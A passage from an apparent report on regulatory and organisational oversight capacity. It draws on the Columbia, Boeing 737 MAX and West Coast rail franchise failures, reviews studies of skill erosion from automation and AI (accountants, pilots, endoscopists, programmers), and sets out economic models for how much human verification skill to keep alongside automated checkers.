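The procurement study uses NASA as its benchmark of competence, but seven years before its data begin, NASA managers accepted a wrong answer about damage to a space shuttle. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The official inquiry, by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), concluded that the foam had broken through the wing's leading edge and let in hot gas during re-entry.

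The proposal in this case was an engineering assessment by the Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers. The team studied the strike while Columbia was in orbit and reported that the damage should not endanger the return. NASA's Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, accepted the assessment and continued the mission without getting pictures of the wing.

To estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles, a Boeing engineer in Houston used a model called Crater. Its makers had checked it against debris of up to three cubic inches, and this piece of foam was hundreds of times larger. The engineer had used Crater only twice before and doubted whether it was suitable here, but did not consult Boeing's more experienced engineers in California, who had previously handled such work. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles. The team discounted the result because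 the model usually overestimated damage. That was reasonable for small debris, but nobody had tested whether it was also true for debris this large.

Some of the missing knowledge did not exist anywhere. The leading edge was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a different material from the tiles, and nobody had fired a large piece of foam at it. When investigators did so in July 2003, the foam made a hole about 16 inches across. An expert could have advised in January that the existing models could not settle the question and that somebody had to look at the wing.

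The engineers did want images, and the Board counted three separate requests for them. Managers looked for someone who called the images a mandatory requirement, found no one, and stopped the request that had reached the Defense Department. The engineers could hardly prove that the shuttle was unsafe without the images, but the Board said they were left having to do so, when the usual rule was that someone had to prove it was safe.

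The Board also traced the failure to earlier staffing decisions. The shuttle programme had lost well over a third of its workforce in the decade before the accident, and in 1996 NASA had handed much of the daily work to a single contractor. The Board concluded that years of job cuts and outsourcing had removed the experience and hands-on knowledge that NASA had once relied on to oversee safety. On this view, NASA had already lost much of its ability to tell a solid analysis from a weak one when its managers refused the pictures.

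### Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs, but American law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to check much of the work on its behalf. Boeing proposed the design of the 737 MAX, Boeing employees did many of the checks, and the FAA gave the final approval in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

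In both crashes a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, flight-control software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing originally designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A single sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS software to independently assess Boeing's proposals for certifying it. Information about the software had come in fragments, and the groups that received it were not in touch with each other. The panel argued that delegation need not reduce safety if the regulator stays properly involved, and it recommended checking whether the FAA's Boeing office had enough experienced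 specialists.

People at Boeing had the missing knowledge. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In Li's terms, they were reviewers very close to the work, and their employer had a lot to lose. An internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, found that 39 per cent of respondents in this role had felt undue pressure.

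A better-staffed FAA might have asked what happens when the one sensor fails. Asking that requires an engineer who understands flight controls, but not access to Boeing's secrets. However, the engineer would also have had to know that the software had changed since it was first described. The FAA lacked both expertise and information, and each gap made the other harder to notice.

### The West Coast rail franchise

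In August 2012 the UK Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would take over the main railway between London and Glasgow from Virgin Trains. Virgin challenged the decision in court. While preparing its defence, the department found serious mistakes in its calculations, and in October it cancelled the competition for the contract. The government later put the cost to taxpayers at about £50 million or more, much of it to refund the bidders. Sam Laidlaw, a company chief executive who also sat on the department's board, led the official inquiry, which reported in December.

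The train companies submitted the proposals, a team of officials evaluated them, and a committee of officials set a key condition before ministers approved the choice. Each winning bidder's parent company would have to promise a loan, so that it could not simply walk away if passenger numbers were lower than expected. A bid with higher payments to the government in later years was riskier and required a larger loan.

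Officials calculated the size of the loans with an economic model that the department had built for another purpose. The model's results were in 2010 prices, but the officials did not adjust them for inflation. At 3 per cent inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £150 million 14 years later, so the loans were much too small. The committee then adjusted the figures by its own judgement, which the guidance to bidders did not allow, and settled on about £200 million for FirstGroup and £40 million for Virgin.

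The missing knowledge, ordinary financial modelling, wasn't rare. People who knew the model could have explained what its results meant, and any competent financial adviser could have asked them. But the department had hired outside lawyers and technical consultants for the competition and no outside financial advisers, at a time when the government was discouraging spending on consultants. It had also cut staff and reorganised, and Laidlaw found that it had lost experienced people and that no sufficiently senior person was clearly in charge. The department had therefore reduced its own expertise without buying any to replace it, which British nuclear regulation prohibits through its requirement to remain an "intelligent customer".

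### Haste, conflicts of interest and unheard experts

A lack of expertise is not the only explanation for these failures, and for some of them it may not be the best one.

All three organisations were under time pressure. NASA had promised to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and its managers worried that the foam problem would delay the next launches. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Laidlaw criticised the franchise timetable as too tight for a new and complicated kind of contract. But Columbia was in orbit for 16 days, long enough to take pictures of the wing, and the Mission Management Team met only five times although the rules required daily meetings. Pressure about future launches may explain why NASA's managers didn't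 want bad news, but it doesn't show that they had no time to check.

Conflict of interest is the strongest alternative explanation in the case of the 737 MAX. Boeing's representatives had the expertise and the information, so more training would have achieved little. A remedy would have to change whom the checkers answer to, or add checkers who answer only to the regulator. The regulator's staff would then need enough knowledge to challenge Boeing, so this remedy also depends on in-house expertise. Conflict of interest explains much less about the rail franchise, where officials misread a model, an error that required no bad motive.

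NASA's engineers, like those at Oroville Dam, understood the danger but could not get the decision changed. The House committee described similar cases at the FAA, in which managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including one about how well the 737 MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed.

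Even when an organisation has experts, its managers need enough expertise to recognise which one to listen to. During Columbia's flight, managers took reassurance from a respected specialist in tiles, although the wing's leading edge was not made of tiles. A manager who knew the difference would have had a reason to ask for someone else. The people in charge at NASA needed some knowledge of their own, though much less than the engineers had, to see that the request for pictures deserved an answer.

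Causes are hard to separate in the statistical studies too. California's retirements increase workloads as well as removing expertise, part-time legislators lack time as well as knowledge, and the German boards with the least financial experience also had the most politicians. A highway department could respond to the retirement figures by hiring more junior engineers, but this wouldn't solve the problem if it had lost judgement. The finding about project heads suggests that judgement matters in its own right, because the engineers compared were doing the same job, though pay is only a rough measure of their skill.

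Of the three cases, the rail franchise is the one where in-house expertise alone would most likely have changed the outcome. The officials had the model's results and the authority to correct the loans, and they had no obvious reason to want the wrong figure, but they needed someone to ask whether the numbers included inflation.

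## How does handing work to AI weaken the ability to check it?

NASA, the highway departments and the rail officials lost expertise when people left or contractors took over the work. AI can also weaken the expertise of people who stay. They stop doing a task themselves, and some years later they can no longer tell whether someone else has done it properly.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when they have to step in. Bainbridge also noticed that an automated plant's first supervisors are usually its former manual operators, who rely on skills from their old job that their successors will have had no chance to learn.

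An oversight body that hands work to AI loses verification capacity, the ability of its people to detect a specified kind of error without the automated tool they normally use. It can lose this ability for one kind of error and keep it for another. For example, an engineer may still catch a wrong total in a dam plan but no longer notice that the ground survey is missing.

### Four ways to lose it

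Suppose the invented water company plants 20 errors in its five reviewers' ordinary work, and the reviewers catch 16. Three years later, with AI drafting the plans, the company repeats the test and they catch 10. The fall has at least four possible causes, and the total doesn't show which of them apply.

The reviewers may have stopped paying attention, or stopped forming their own view, because the AI draft is usually good. If so, their score should go back to about 16 when they work without the tool. If their skill has instead decayed from lack of practice, they will still score badly without it, even when rested and trying hard.

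Newcomers may never have learned the skill. In that case, veterans do well without the tool, but recent recruits do worse than the veterans did at the same stage of their careers. Finally, the experts may have left without being replaced. Everyone who took both tests would then score as before, but the company would no longer have the two people who used to catch the hardest errors.

Before it spends money on a fix, a company needs to know whether its experts have lost their skills, resigned, or stopped paying attention when the AI system is running. Refresher training won't bring back someone who has resigned, and hiring another expert won't help much if the new one stops paying attention too.

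### An accounting firm without its software

All four appear in a case that Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. They studied a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp, through 25 interviews with 16 people inside and outside the firm. They had planned to ask about automation in general, but found by chance that experienced accountants were struggling with a task that used to be routine.

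The task was fixed asset management, which includes working out how much value a client's buildings, machines and vehicles lose each year. In AccComp's country, the accounts and the tax return follow different rules. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts but €25,000 a year for tax. After three years, the two records differ by €45,000. An accountant has to keep track of that difference, because it grows every year and becomes hard to trace.

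In 2008 the firm adopted specialised software for this work. The accountants entered purchase prices and chose depreciation methods, and the software did the rest. It kept up with changes in tax law, produced reports that looked like the tax office's own form, explained its calculations, and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The frequent errors of the manual system disappeared.

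In 2015 managers withdrew the software because they wanted one central accounting system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to Excel for much of the work. The accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date was unhappy with the decision and soon left. Some months later clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. The software had always done this, and one accountant admitted that "we kind of didn't even know". The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's supplier to trace the missing amounts and correct the reports.

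Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a feedback loop. The work was tedious, so the accountants relied on the software. Because it was reliable, they became complacent and put less thought into the task. They stopped following what the software was doing (activity awareness, in the researchers' terms), keeping up their knowledge of the tax rules (competence maintenance) and examining reports before sending them off (output assessment). One accountant often tuned out during internal training because the software took care of the content. Another copied its suggested replies straight into answers to the tax office. As the accountants' skills faded, the task became harder to do by hand, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

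Managers were part of a second feedback loop. The software saved time and caused no visible trouble, so they saw no need to insist on training or to test anyone's skills.

This case combines the four causes. An accountant with 15 years at the firm had become unsure how to do the task. Two colleagues had started around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points. Copying the suggested replies was a lapse of independent judgement, and the resignation removed much of the remaining expertise.

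### Why nobody noticed

While the software worked, an accountant who understood a report and one who didn't would send the tax office the same correct document, so the document didn't show how skilled the accountant was. The tax office also gave the accountants less feedback than before, because their reports now contained few mistakes for it to query.

The software's explanations may have added to the problem. The accountants felt reassured that they could look up the reasoning whenever they needed it, but they hardly ever did. Managers had a named expert and a training programme, which looked like adequate safeguards. The head of the unit, who knew fixed assets well, discovered the gap when she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and was told they came from the software's report.

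In an earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) call this kind of loss latent because it becomes apparent only when the automation is removed. Most organisations never switch off a system that works, so they may never discover the loss.

The accountants did recover. They worked backwards from old spreadsheets and studied the tax rules, and the firm made training compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. But the study relies on people's memories, nobody tested the accountants before or after, and only four of those interviewed had lost skills themselves. Poor planning also contributed to the missing entries, because the managers who removed the software didn't know how much it did. A full list of its functions might have prevented the problem without restoring anyone's skill.

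### Pilots and endoscopists

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still fly well by hand, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on these tasks.

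The result is discouraging for oversight because judging a plan is more like recognising a failed instrument than moving the controls. However, the study was small and had no record of how well its pilots had performed before they got used to automation.

The best-known study of AI and lost skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and three months after four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell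 from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

The fall is too large to be due to chance alone, but the study's design can't show that the endoscopists lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in total. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that they don't report how long the endoscopists spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can considerably affect how many adenomas are found. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also fell the most, as one would expect if they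 had simply had an unusually good first three months.

When the endoscopists used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before the tool arrived. Their skill may have eroded so much that AI only partly made up for the loss. A change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates after the tool arrived, both with and without AI.

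Even if AI did cause the fall, skill decay is an odd explanation, because these endoscopists had 27.6 years of experience on average and three months isn't long to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is a loss of attention rather than skill.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this one study that directly tested clinicians' skill after exposure to AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since used a Norwegian trial to provide a second test. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7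 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. But those in this second group who had found the most growths at the start performed a larger share of the final colonoscopies. Once the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists, the group's rate barely changed from the first phase to the last. AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they used it but had no measurable effect on their skill afterwards.

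Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. That would again suggest that attention was the cause. But the Norwegian result does not rule out a similar loss among experienced endoscopists, because its margin of error for them includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held up after the tool arrived, but that study ran for three years, long enough for the endoscopists to have improved for other reasons.

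### Learning a new skill with AI

Newcomers are easier to study, because researchers can randomly choose which of them get AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library that helps programs do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the concepts, could read code and could find faults in it, as a code reviewer must.

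The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17 per cent. It finished slightly faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns:

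| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
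| Took the AI's code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who left the checking to AI scored lowest. The fastest group and the highest-scoring group both had AI write the code, so a manager who saw only the finished program could not have told them apart. The groups were tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better or keener learners.

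Anthropic, where Tamkin works, points out that the quiz covered material people had used only minutes before, so the experiment did not measure what they would remember a year later. The assistant was GPT-4o, an older model in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require less thought from the user. In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of those told to work without AI used it anyway, so a company planning AI-free practice may face the same problem.

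A low score can also mean that people gave up. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate effort from ability in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave people fraction problems and let them skip any they didn't want to do. Some had an AI assistant for the first 11 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. This was the better controlled of their two fraction experiments. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who never had it.

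People who had mostly asked AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the problems, 12 points less than the group without AI. They also skipped 13 per cent, against 7 per cent in that group. Even if they had solved every extra problem they skipped, half the gap would remain. People who had asked for hints did about as well as those without AI, but they too had chosen how to use it, so the hints may not be the reason. Participants are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour, so missed practice and reduced effort are likelier causes. They faced no penalty for wrong answers, so they had less reason to persist than a reviewer who has to sign off a plan.

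People who already have the skill can stop paying attention just as quickly. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when people who keep approving an AI agent's requests stop looking closely at them. The falling refusals in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands fit this description, since people don't forget how to program within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI on human feedback, so careless approvals could also affect how later systems behave.

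### When AI teaches

Other experiments found gains in skill. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI tool improved more than those who practised alone, and with less effort. In a second experiment, people who were only shown an AI-written letter did as well as those who used the tool. They seem to have learned from a good example.

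The design of the tool also matters. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used a system built for teaching gained about half a standard deviation more than those with a plain assistant. The system's advantage over an AI set up to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but the study reviewed past records of only six people.

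These findings are consistent with Shen and Tamkin's. Most of what makes a cover letter good is visible on the page, but a program can run correctly even when the learner has missed a concept it depends on. A dam plan is more like the program, because its most important assumptions may not be written down.

An organisation can't assume that its staff use AI in ways that teach them. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Two of them could submit equally good work while one was learning and the other was letting AI replace practice. Yao linked their records to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that people qualify for those contests when they use AI to add to their practice, but not when they use it as a replacement.

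*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly argues that the usage records AI companies collect show people applying skills they already have, but not whether new skills are forming. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and nobody has the data to know whether it is.

### When experts leave

AI may also leave an organisation with fewer people who can check its work. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers see plausible AI output, conclude that AI has replaced their experts' abilities, and hire fewer people. Fewer juniors then learn from seniors, and nobody can take over when the seniors leave. Rohde notes that Salesforce, a business software company, said AI had reduced some of its need to hire engineers.

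Rohde offers an argument but no new data. Companies also cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, and an executive may prefer to credit AI rather than admit that sales are weak. Checking the argument would require comparing similar teams that adopted AI at different times and counting how many people in each could still pass a test without it. For now, the best figures on losing experts come from cases that didn't involve AI, such as the retirements of California's highway engineers.

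### Does a checker need to be able to do the work?

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people who drive automatic cars need to know how to change gears by hand. In their 2018 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research in which workers made up for knowing less about a task by knowing more about the system that did it. AccComp had seven years of more accurate reports and less tedious work, followed by perhaps two difficult years. If it had kept the software, losing the skills might have seemed worthwhile.

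AccComp's accountants were still legally responsible for reports they could no longer check. If the software had made a subtle mistake in 2013, they would probably have sent the faulty report to the tax office. A skill is obsolete for an oversight body only if nobody there will ever need it to catch errors without the tool.

A more hopeful argument is that people can often judge work they can't produce, so an organisation can let AI do the writing and keep only the ability to evaluate it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some support for and against this. Programmers seemed to learn to find faults by writing code and making mistakes, but the two highest scorers in the table had AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code.

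Casner's pilots could still fly by hand but had trouble recognising a failed instrument, which suggests that people can also stay good at doing a task while getting worse at checking it. An organisation that has its engineers write an occasional plan without AI may therefore keep them good at writing plans but not at finding faults in them. If it wants reviewers who can find faults, it should probably have them practise doing so.

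## How much expertise should an organisation keep, and why might it keep too little?

Reviewers need to practise without AI to stay able to find faults, and this costs money because they work more slowly. An organisation therefore has to decide how much skill is worth paying for. Gan and Gan (2026) model that decision in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* and find that an organisation may sensibly let most of its expertise lapse, even if it foresees the loss and pays for all the harm its mistakes cause.

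### An automated checker that sometimes fails

The organisation in the model has to catch one specified kind of error, such as the omission of a ground survey from a dam plan. It has three sources of evidence: basic checks that need no special training, its reviewers' skill, and an automated checker. The checker usually works, but sometimes it is unavailable or can't handle the work.

Reviewers lose 15 per cent of their skill each period. They gain skill from routine practice and from training, both of which take effect in the next period. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for so as to minimise their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors (the harm multiplied by its probability).

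Gan and Gan measure each source by how well it separates faulty work from sound work, on a scale where the three amounts add up. In their illustration, basic checks contribute 0.25, skill contributes K and the checker contributes G, which drops to zero when the checker fails. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work, their chance of detecting an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The 5 per cent limit matters because reviewers could otherwise catch every error by rejecting everything.

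Suppose K is 2.46. One more unit of skill raises detection by 11 percentage points when there is no checker, by about 7 with a weak checker (G = 2.25) and by only 0.1 with a very good one (G = 16). If m is the chance of missing an error while the checker works, the condition behind this pattern is

∂²m/∂K∂G > 0

Extra skill always reduces m, but by less when G is higher. The organisation buys skill until the last unit is worth no more than it costs, so it buys less when the checker improves.

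The table shows the illustration for three checkers, each of which has worked for a long time before it fails.

| Checker | Skill kept (K) | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

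With the most informative checker, the organisation stops all routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker first fails, its reviewers catch 21.5 per cent of errors, not much more than the roughly 13 per cent that untrained people would catch. The organisation starts rebuilding expertise at once, and after ten periods the gap between the most and least informative checkers has shrunk to 6 percentage points.

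The organisation has not made a mistake by its own standard, because over a long run that includes the failures, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the most informative checker and 15.0 per cent with the least informative. During failures alone, however, it misses 41.3 per cent with the most informative checker and 23.0 per cent with the least. An accounting firm might accept that trade, since it can correct a report later, but there is more reason for concern for a dam owner, who can't undo a flood.

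These numbers come from assumed values, not data. The illustration assumes the checker is down a fifth of the time, which would be a lot for commercial software. An organisation with a more dependable checker would have even less reason to keep skill.

The length of each failure matters as well as the total time a checker is down. Two checkers could each be down a fifth of the time, one in brief, scattered failures and the other in long ones. When failures are long, a first unit of skill is worth more than twice as much during a failure as while the checker works. The organisation therefore has a strong reason to retrain people once a failure has begun, but by then training may come too late.

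### Waiting for training to work

Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target without the checker. Its people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails has no effect until four periods later. Existing skill must therefore cover the current decision and the next three. A starting level of 1 would fall to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 over those next three decisions. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

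In general, the starting stock has to be K*/q^(L−1), where K* is the required skill, q is the share that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training takes effect. People already in training reduce the requirement. If they add 0.2 in the next period, a starting stock of about 1.15 is enough.

An organisation that can safely postpone its decisions may not need a reserve of expertise. The invented water company's board could probably delay its vote on a ten-year plan for a few months, but a regulator can't delay its decisions during an emergency.

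### Guaranteeing a minimum

An organisation, or its regulator, could require reviewers to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculate how much this would add to the total cost per period, including expected harm, for organisations that start with a skill level of 2.5. Without the requirement, that cost is 1.835 with the least informative checker, 1.203 with the intermediate one and 0.701 with the most informative. The requirement adds nothing with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already keep enough skill. With the most informative checker it adds 0.106, or about 15 per cent.

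Even with the guarantee, the organisation pays 0.807 with the best checker, a third less than with the intermediate one. This is fairly encouraging, because the organisation can have both good tools and competent people if it spends part of what the tool saves on keeping those people competent. A guaranteed minimum also means that nobody has to estimate how often rare failures happen.

Reviewers can also catch more errors by objecting more often, but they then hold up more sound proposals. If they wrongly flag 20 per cent of sound proposals instead of 5 per cent while the checker is down, detection in the most exposed organisation rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent with no extra skill. Catching 90 per cent of errors takes a skill level of 8.31 if reviewers may wrongly flag up to 5 per cent of sound proposals, and 4.26 if they may flag up to 20 per cent. In the extreme case, the organisation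 approves nothing until the checker is back, which takes no skill.

### Measuring what people can still catch

To use any of these results, an organisation has to know how much skill it has. Gan and Gan would test reviewers with and without the checker on a mix of sound and faulty work they haven't seen before, with planted errors where real ones are too rare. The test must include sound work because a reviewer at the water company who rejected every plan would catch all 20 planted errors.

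The score is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Take reviewers who catch 50 per cent of errors unaided and wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work. Their d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645, and its square is 2.71. Untrained people would score 0.25, so these reviewers' skill is 2.46. With the checker they catch 91.1 per cent of errors, which gives a squared score of 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25.

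Scoring the checker alone on the same work helps show whether people use it well. If it scores much more than 6.25 by itself, the reviewers may be deferring to it, or they and the checker may be relying on the same evidence. A checker that only reports pass or fail will also add less than it could. If the checker's solo score drops on newer work, it may be failing without anyone noticing.

Such tests have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the reviewers' squared score of 2.71 has a standard error of about 0.8. That is precise enough to show that the reviewers are far below the 8.56 needed to catch 90 per cent of errors, but not to detect the 0.37 they would lose in one period without practice. A team that reviews code every day could run tests of this size, but a board that sees four plans a year could not run them on its own proposals. The tests also measure only how well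 reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

Repeated tests, combined with records of practice and training, would show how fast skill fades and what restores it. Gan and Gan also propose a trial to test whether better checkers erode skill. Teams doing similar work would all receive a checking tool in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison. Researchers would test everyone's unaided detection before the rollout and repeatedly afterwards. They would also give extra training to randomly chosen teams to see whether it prevents a decline.

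Unlike the before-and-after colonoscopy study, this design could separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the work. If skill held steady despite less practice, the model's assumption about decay would probably be wrong for that task. If cheap training kept skill steady, organisations would have an easy remedy.

### When the result fails

The result depends on people adding information while the checker works. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies workers who are less able than the AI. Involving them lowers output while the AI works, and their skill matters only when the AI fails. In the single-firm version, the firm preserves less skill if future AI will fail less often, because it expects to need its people less. Improvements in the quality of the future AI's work don't change how much skill the firm preserves.

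Workers also find it harder to maintain their skill when the AI fails less often, because they get less practice. With Singh and colleagues' example values, workers must stay involved in 57 per cent of the work to maintain their skill when the AI fails 45 per cent of the time. The same formula gives 92 per cent when the AI fails 5 per cent of the time. The model that suits an oversight body depends on whether its reviewers know things that the tool doesn't, such as the history of a particular dam.

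Gan and Gan's result also depends on the limit on false alarms. In the model, it always holds if the limit is above about 2.3 per cent. Under a stricter limit, it holds if the working checker and the basic checks alone catch at least half of all errors. Otherwise, a better checker can make extra skill more valuable. Outside the model, a tool that finds evidence only an expert can interpret can have the same effect.

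The sources of evidence must also be independent. If a reviewer and an AI checker both started from Oroville's final geological report, they would probably make the same mistake about the rock. Adding up their separate scores would then overstate what they could catch together.

For AI, the weakest assumption may be that people know when the checker has failed. Managers at the accounting firm AccComp knew that its software was no longer available because they had withdrawn it themselves. But nothing alerts people when an AI checker misses a new kind of flaw, and a reserve of skill helps only once somebody recognises the failure.

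The model also leaves out attackers who deliberately time errors. An attacker would introduce them just as the checker failed after working for a long time, when even the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5 per cent of errors. Unlike a policy of minimising average harm, a guaranteed minimum would still protect the organisation at that moment against the kinds of error it covers.

### Where the next experts come from

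Gan and Gan treat skill as a single stock and don't ask how beginners become experts. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, people build up experience through routine work and simulated practice, and steadily lose part of it. Experience settles at

(T_m + T_sim)/d

where T_m is the share of time they spend on routine work, T_sim is the share they spend on simulation and d is the rate of loss. Suppose staff spend 40 per cent of their time on routine work, do no simulations and lose experience at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Their experience settles at 4. If AI cuts routine work to 10 per cent of their time, it settles at 1. In the model, the cost of verifying a piece of work is inversely proportional to experience, so it quadruples. The paper's name for this process is the "Missing Junior Loop".

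To keep experience at 4, staff would have to spend 30 per cent of their time on simulations, exactly the time that AI had freed. But this one-for-one trade follows from the equation rather than from evidence. A fuller version of the model lets simulations vary in quality, and the paper argues that AI could create some that teach faster than ordinary work. Shen and Tamkin's programmers did learn very different amounts in similar times.

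*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models the timing of a similar process, though its dates depend heavily on assumed values. In the model, a firm employs juniors and seniors. AI helps most with codified tasks, which people can learn from written material, and AI suppliers gradually extend it to more of the firm's work. Juniors become seniors only by practising, without AI, on work that AI doesn't yet cover. In the baseline case, juniors leave so much to AI that by 2035 the firm produces new seniors at 36 per cent of the old rate. It has too few seniors from 2032, and the share of work it fails to deliver reaches 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9.1 per cent by 2050.

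The firm could instead have juniors do a fifth of the uncovered work unaided. They would do it less well, so the firm would lose 4.1 per cent of its output in 2035, more than in the baseline. By 2050 it would lose 4.7 per cent, about half as much as in the baseline. A manager whose bonus depends on the next three years has little reason to choose this.

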